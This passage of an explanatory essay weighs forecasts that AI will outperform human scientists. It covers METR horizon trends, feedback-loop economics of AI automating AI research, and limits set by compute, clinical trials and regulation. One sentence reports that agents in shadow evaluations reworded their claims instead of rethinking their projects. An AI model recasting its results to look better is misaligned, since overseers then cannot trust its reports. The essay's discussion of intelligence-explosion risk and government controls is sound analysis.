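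Both forecasts are about AI research. For science more broadly, Sam Rodriques expects a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030 and thinks the most promising areas are materials science and the treatment of diseases such as Parkinson's or Alzheimer's. King considers it almost certain that AI will become good enough to win Nobel Prizes. In October 2025 he said the question is whether "it will take 50 years or 10", which puts the date at 2075 or 2035. That range is wide given how sure he is of the outcome, but he may only have meant that nobody knows when it will happen.

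The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50 per cent chance by 2034 and a 75 per cent chance by 2045. He gives even odds that AI will surpass the top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields within four years after that. Adding the two medians gives a rough estimate of 2038. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and sides with Lifland's later dates, so his forecast is not independent support for theirs.

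Most of these people have something to gain from being believed. OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to pay for enormous data centres, Rodriques is building the kind of system he predicts, and King helps to organise the Nobel Turing Challenge. They may also have seen results that outsiders haven't. Kokotajlo reports that some company researchers he respects expect automated AI research sooner than he does, while many other researchers expect it later. He gives the earlier forecasts a little weight.

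In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, a group with more varied interests, warn that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

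The paper's summary says only that "some experts think" AI research could be fully automated within the next few years, though news coverage can make the paper sound like a prediction with a date. InfoCom reports that the authors treat an explosion as uncertain. They want governments to prepare for one, which makes sense even if it is unlikely.

### Four premises

The case for expecting machines to outperform scientists soon has four parts.

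1. AI is already near or above human level at the components of research.
2. It is getting better at combining them, along a trend that researchers can measure.
3. As AI automates AI research, progress will speed up further.
4. Nothing outside the software will slow it down much.

The conclusion of the argument for early arrival is that machines will outperform human scientists within a few years. How much each premise matters depends on the field and the date. If the trend in the table continues and applies to research, the dates around 2028 follow without any acceleration. Outside limits hardly matter in mathematics but may matter more than everything else in medicine.

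### A missing component

The evidence that AI has the components is strong in mathematics and good in experimental design, at least when the goal is clear. King adds that machines should be well suited to science because a scientific problem usually requires knowledge of its immediate context rather than of the whole human world, and because nature does not try to deceive an investigator, as a business rival or a hacker might.

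Yolanda Gil thinks AI is missing an important component, the ability to evaluate and adjust its own reasoning, which she calls meta-reasoning. She believes researchers could build it, and that progress would be much faster if a government put a billion dollars into fundamental research. But she expects Nobel-worthy discoveries by AI to remain far off if language models keep getting most of the attention.

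The behavior of the agents in the 2026 shadow evaluations supports Gil's objection, because they reworded their claims instead of rethinking their projects. The best reply is that language models seem to be acquiring some of this ability without a new approach. Claude Opus 5.5 beat human experts on TasteVal, which requires it, and Gil spoke about a year before any model could do this. But TasteVal's problems have clear scores, so her objection is weaker for research that can be scored and still mostly holds where judging the result is the hard part.

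### Is the trend flat on real research?

Ramez Naam's criticism of METR's chart is an objection to the second premise. If horizons on OpenAI's own research tasks are growing much more slowly, the dates in the table are far too early. Suppose the 80 per cent horizon on real research is also three hours but doubles only once a year. It would then need until the middle of 2034, instead of the end of 2028, to complete the 8.4 doublings to a six-month project. If the horizon is not growing, extrapolation gives no date.

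METR's own work gives him some support. It tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. Six AI models started from a highly optimised version, each with up to $10,000 to spend. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy about 4 per cent, but The Decoder reports that the agents made only small contributions.

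Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent in AI research to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. People often say that agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. A robot that can reach only low apples is very useful in a fresh orchard but much less useful in one that people have been picking for years. If agents resemble this robot, they will look impressive on new problems but disappointing on mature ones, and any single success rate will depend on which problems the testers chose.

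Defenders of the trend can answer that data from real work may hide improvement. Suppose agents completed 80 per cent of the easy four-hour tasks researchers gave them in June, and 80 per cent of the harder four-hour tasks researchers trusted them with by October. The horizon would look flat although the agents had become much better. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, and it found rapid improvement in November on a suite that included longer and more open-ended work.

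Neither side has the right data. OpenAI uses real tasks, which may change from month to month, and METR uses a stable set of tasks that are tidier than research. Repeating the shadow evaluations on the same unpublished questions with each new generation of models would come closer to settling the disagreement, if the questions stayed secret.

### How strong is the feedback?

The argument for acceleration relies on the fact that people can copy AI. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced models, and Chan and colleagues say that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, who would then help build better models. *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article by 董 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the paper estimates full automation could make AI progress ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

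This estimate depends on the return to research, meaning how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when research effort doubles. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If the return is above 1, those researchers more than double its efficiency again, but if it is below 1, each round achieves less than the last. Studies of three areas of AI research give central estimates between about 1.2 and 1.9, but they use data from years when people did the research.

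Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find that the feedback is too weak at present. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and chips. Better AI makes research more productive, research makes training more efficient, and efficient training produces better AI. The strength of the whole loop is the product of its links:

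loop strength = return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of efficiency on AI

The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the loop's links is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 40 benchmarks, and this makes the last link about 6.5. The product therefore reaches 1 if a one-point rise in the index makes research about 15 per cent more productive (1 ÷ 6.5). They estimate from engineers' reported gains that the actual figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents arrived.

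That makes the loop strength about 0.6 (1 × 0.09 × 6.5). If people improve efficiency by 1 per cent, AI's help eventually adds another 0.6 per cent, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 per cent. On these numbers, AI already amplifies human progress a good deal, but the acceleration would fade without continued human effort and new chips.

The 9 per cent is very uncertain. In surveys, technical workers say AI makes them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain for Mythos Preview. The result also depends on the return to research. A return of 1.2, the low end of the range in the September paper, would lower the threshold from 15 to 13 per cent, and a return of 1.9 would lower it to 8, which AI would already have passed. The two papers may not define research effort identically, but the comparison shows that the calculation is close to giving the opposite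 answer.

Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger. They quote OpenAI as saying in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from about $150 in June to roughly $600 in late August. But these figures measure what goes into research, and agents could use four times as much computing without producing four times as many discoveries. In a METR (2026) note, two of the same researchers write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming.

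Computing power for experiments is probably the most serious of those bottlenecks. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and similar work, and only 10 per cent for final training runs. If 1,000 researchers share 100,000 chips, each has 100. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would have a tenth of a chip each, before counting the chips needed to run the AI researchers themselves. They could think far more carefully about each experiment but could not run many more.

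Some kinds of improvement also have a limit. A program that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can become only twice as efficient. AI might therefore cause a burst of progress that ends when it has used up the improvements it is good at finding. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, argues in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* that Anthropic has demonstrated only faster coding under human control, and that general intelligence will take new ideas. His first claim was a fair description of most of the evidence, though agents have since done well at choosing experiments too.

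Even a self-sustaining loop might not speed up the rest of science much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. AI could rapidly get better at optimising code and at much of mathematics, because a computer can check the answers, while its understanding of cells improved at the old rate for lack of data. The September paper's "years of progress in months" refers to progress in AI, and we would need a further argument to show that biology would keep up.

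### Cells, patients and power stations

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that once the total amount of thinking AI can do rivals the human total, research effort of all kinds will grow far faster than it ever has, enough to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the AI total is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. They accept that the speed-up would be uneven. Mathematics and computer science would gain most, while particle physics and drug development would gain less because their experiments are slow or expensive.

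Suppose that finding a new drug takes two years and testing it in patients takes eight. An AI that found drugs instantly would cut the total from ten years to eight. Institutions also add delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine in the United States took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

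Alexander suspects that new technology also requires many people to spend time tinkering with the latest tools before anyone sees what to build next. If each generation of tools takes more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence could fit a century of inventions into one year. But he points out that the pace of invention has risen enormously since ancient times, so he doesn't take today's pace as a limit.

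AI can choose better drugs to test, even though it can't make a patient's disease progress faster. If one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds today and AI raised that to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many treatments. Running many experiments at once, as the robotic laboratory at Ginkgo did, would help too. Slow experiments therefore don't rule out faster science, but these gains don't show that biology will keep pace with software.

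Research on a computer escapes most of these delays but needs chips, electricity and money. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power in about 2028, which is also the date that several of the forecasts give. Governments could also slow progress on purpose. Chan and colleagues suggest that they develop ways to limit how fast AI capabilities advance and to shut down dangerous experiments, which would help to prevent the explosion that the paper describes.

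All of this concerns how fast science could go, not whether machines could do it better than people. Human scientists have to wait for the same cells and patients, so a machine could become better than them at choosing which drugs to test even if every trial still took eight years. But slow trials would leave its developers with few finished trials to train it on, and would make it hard to tell when it had surpassed people. If a machine surpassed the best drug researchers in 2028, the trials that would prove it might not finish until 2036.
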